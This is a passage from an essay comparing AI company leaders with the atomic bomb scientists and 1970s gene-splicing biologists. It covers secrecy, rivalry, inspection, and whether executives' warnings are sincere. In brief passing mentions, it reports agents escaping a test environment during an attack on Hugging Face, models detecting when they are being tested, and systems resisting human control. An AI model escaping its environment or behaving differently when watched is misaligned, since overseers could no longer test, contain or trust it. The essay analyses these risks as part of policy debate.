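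The government owned the bomb and built it to win a war that Congress had declared. CAFE contrasts this with the Genesis Mission, a US government AI program whose private partners will work under commercial terms that officials have yet to settle. The AI companies' models differ even more from the bomb project, because the companies own them and sell access to them. Among the earlier employers, General Electric is the most similar to the AI companies, since it also made money from the technology. But the three General Electric engineers had to leave before they campaigned against nuclear power, whereas Hubinger warned the public about AI and kept his job.

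Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. In both cases one person's decision might harm millions, though the harm from a released model comes later, when people misuse it. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and Gibbons sees similar unease about AI executives. But the comparison leaves out competition. A competitor may release a model similar to one that an AI company holds back, whereas no American missile flies if the president decides against a launch.

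In 1945 both the weapon and the warnings about it were secret. Today anybody can read Amodei's essays, but only insiders can examine the strongest models, so the public sees the warnings but little of the evidence. More secrecy would not necessarily make the technology safer. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how Szilard asked physicists in 1939 to stop publishing on fission, though he could not enforce the request. Soviet physicists later noticed that such papers were disappearing from an American journal, thought this confirmed their suspicions, and pressed their government harder to act. An AI company that suddenly stopped publishing on one subject could give its rivals the same kind of clue.

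Ord (2022) also studied secrecy in the bomb project. According to Hatz's summary, Ord concluded that AI companies would leak their main ideas even with security as tight as Los Alamos's, so a leading company that left safety research until the last moment would have little time for it before rivals caught up.

### What might go wrong, and who agrees

Nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly because someone may choose to use them, while the gene splicers feared that a modified organism would escape by accident. AI developers warn about both deliberate misuse and accidents, and also about systems that resist human control. These dangers call for different precautions. Screening customers might stop a terrorist from using a model to design a germ, but it would not stop an AI agent from escaping during a company's own tests.

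CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* suggests comparing AI with nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would disrupt the climate and then food supplies, rather than with nuclear war itself. It argues that AI does harm through chains of smaller disruptions, such as disinformation that weakens trust. This comparison fits some present harms better than a comparison with the bomb, but it leaves out the sudden loss of control that Amodei and Hubinger fear.

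The physicists of 1945 disagreed about Japan and Russia, but hardly any doubted that a working bomb would kill a great many people. There is no such agreement about AI. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls human extinction a story that the industry has imposed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the fears as "made up", and Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reports that the US president and Chinese authorities also rejected them. Huang sells chips to AI companies, so he has as much financial interest in dismissing the danger as critics say AI executives have in exaggerating it.

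The dispute over mirror bacteria is more similar, because it also concerns something nobody has built. Adamala and her colleagues divided their argument into steps, some of which researchers can test with harmless molecules. AI researchers can also test parts of their own argument. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can escape a test environment and do damage. It did not show that a more capable system would kill people or that nobody could stop it, which are the steps experts disagree about most.

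### Rivals and inspections

The AI executives' reason for continuing is an old one. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) quotes a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists in Britain. They thought an atomic bomb would kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use. But they also thought that Germany might be building one, that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, and that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar weapon.

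This reasoning is only partly convincing for AI. A British bomb might have deterred a German one, and a powerful American AI might likewise deter a government from attacking with its own AI. But if the danger is that people lose control of the technology, a second system that nobody controls doesn't protect anyone from the first. An AI company can answer that a careful developer's system might help contain a careless one's. That would require the company to know how to control its own system, and Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for doing that with superintelligence.

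Competition between American AI companies is a bit like that between gene-splicing laboratories, since the competitors know one another and a single government could regulate them all. Competition with China is more like the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union. Hatz cites a study concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Amodei's proposal for democratic countries to agree first and approach authoritarian ones later could raise the same suspicion in China.

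Enforcing a limit would also require a way to detect cheating. Inspectors in 1946 could have looked for mines and enormous industrial plants. Several works in Hatz's review treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium, because training a frontier model takes so many of them. But companies use the same chips for harmless work, and counting them doesn't show what they are computing. Developers can also copy a finished model, unlike a kilogram of plutonium. Enforcement was easier for the biologists once NIH could withhold research grants, but AI companies get most of their money from customers and investors.

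### If the physicists were sincere, are AI developers?

Defenders of AI developers often use the physicists to answer the suspicion that nobody would build something they really feared. Their argument has three steps:

1. Some of the scientists who built the bomb sincerely warned about it.
2. AI developers who build and warn are in a similar position.
3. So they may be sincere as well.

There is good evidence for the first step. In the spring of 1941 James Chadwick, who later headed the British team at Los Alamos, realized that some country would eventually build the bomb, and he began taking sleeping pills. In a 1969 interview that Tallarita quotes, Chadwick said he had taken them ever since and thought he had not missed a night in 28 years. He was relying on memory, but he would not have taken pills for that long as advertising. We can't generalize from him to the physicists as a group,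 though, because Rotblat thought most of them were content to let others decide.

The comparison in the second step is weaker, because the physicists did not control the weapon and drew no revenue from it. A scientist in Chicago who opposed bombing a city could protest or leave but could not withhold the bomb, whereas Amodei can withhold a model. The physicists also owned no shares that might rise when they described the bomb's power.

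Invented numbers show why this matters. Take 100 sincere and 100 insincere builders, as before. Suppose that in 1945 secrecy and fear of the Army silence many people, so that 40 of the sincere scientists warn and only 5 of the insincere ones, who have little to gain:

40 / (40 + 5) ≈ 89%

The earlier figures for a warning that carries little risk for the speaker fit today's company heads better, and they gave only a 57% probability of sincerity. On those figures, a physicist's warning would be much better evidence of sincerity than the same words from a company head. The company head's warning would still count slightly in his favor. It would count against him only if insincere executives were more likely to warn than sincere ones, and a critic would need separate evidence of that.

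The objection also applies less to staff than to executives. Hubinger doesn't decide what Anthropic releases, so his position is closer than Amodei's to that of a scientist at the Chicago laboratory, although he works for a company that profits from the technology. For executives, the physicists' example shows only that a person can build something dangerous and sincerely warn about it. It is weak evidence of how many executives do both.

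### If the biologists paused, why don't AI developers?

Critics use the biologists to argue that AI developers don't believe their own warnings:

1. The biologists feared their experiments, so they paused them.
2. Anybody who sincerely fears their own work will pause it.
3. AI developers have not paused.
4. So they do not sincerely fear their work.

The first statement is mostly true, though the pause covered only two kinds of experiment, and Watson soon regretted signing the letter. The second is false as a general rule, since Szilard, Chadwick and Sakharov all feared weapons they were helping to build and kept working. People can also believe in a danger without acting on it. Tallarita says he has warned his friends about AI for years, yet the possibility that it will kill everyone "has not affected my life choices in any meaningful way".

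OpenAI's training pause and Anthropic's six-week delay were limited, and both companies kept selling AI, but these steps came closer to a pause than critics acknowledge when they say AI developers have not paused.

The main problem with the comparison is that the biologists' pause was short and everybody shared it, so nobody fell behind by joining. AI companies have no such arrangement. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (2026) describes their situation as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does.

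Suppose five companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%

If one company stops, the chance falls to

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

If one of the five companies stops alone, it bears the full loss and removes less than a fifth of the danger, whereas the danger would disappear if all five stopped. A frightened executive could reasonably refuse to stop alone and still want a joint halt. The calculation assumes that the other four don't change their behavior. They might slow down if the leader did, or they might take its customers and speed up. In a model in Hatz's review, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and money spent on safety can add to the risk if it encourages companies to release less mature systems sooner.

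Berg behaved much as the calculation would suggest, even though he stopped alone in 1971. Hardly anybody else could do his experiment then, so by stopping he removed most of the danger that worried Pollack. By 1974 many laboratories could splice genes, and Berg asked everybody to stop.

Critics would do better to ask whether the executives are trying to arrange a joint pause. Berg and the other signers asked for one and then organized the conference that decided how to end it. Altman and Brockman have named no stopping point, OpenAI has reportedly lobbied against mandatory audits, and Amodei opposes a pause. These choices are better evidence of insincerity than the executives' failure to stop unilaterally, but they don't prove it, since someone who fears AI could share Amodei's worry about authoritarian rivals.

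### What has no close precedent

The heads of AI companies both decide to build the technology and warn the public about it, roles that different people used to hold. Berg had the most similar power to stop, since he ran his own laboratory and could cancel an experiment, but he had no customers or shareholders. General Electric is the closest commercial case. It told the regulator about a flaw it had found in a reactor it was selling, but it assured the public that its plants were safe. Oppenheimer had a comparable position in his field, but he only advised on the use of the bomb, which the president decided.

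Altman and Amodei are also unusual in asking the government to restrain their own companies while it mostly declines. The atomic scientists asked Truman's advisers, who wanted the bomb, to hold back. In the 1970s, biologists made recommendations that NIH soon turned into rules. The atomic scientists' campaign for international control may be the nearest case, since in 1946 they asked governments for limits on their own field and didn't get them. But they didn't run the bomb factories, so they couldn't shut them down while they waited.

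AI systems can also help design their successors, and models can now detect when people are testing them. Bacteria come closest to the first ability because they copy themselves, but they do not help developers design better versions. Nothing in the earlier cases resembles the ability to detect tests. NIH relaxed its rules after experiments showed that the laboratory strain was unlikely to survive and spread. Unlike a bacterium, a model might behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested.

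Some atomic bomb scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They used known physics to calculate that it would not, and the first test in July 1945 confirmed this. AI developers have no equivalent calculation, and even an honest test of one model does not show that the next, more capable one will be safe.
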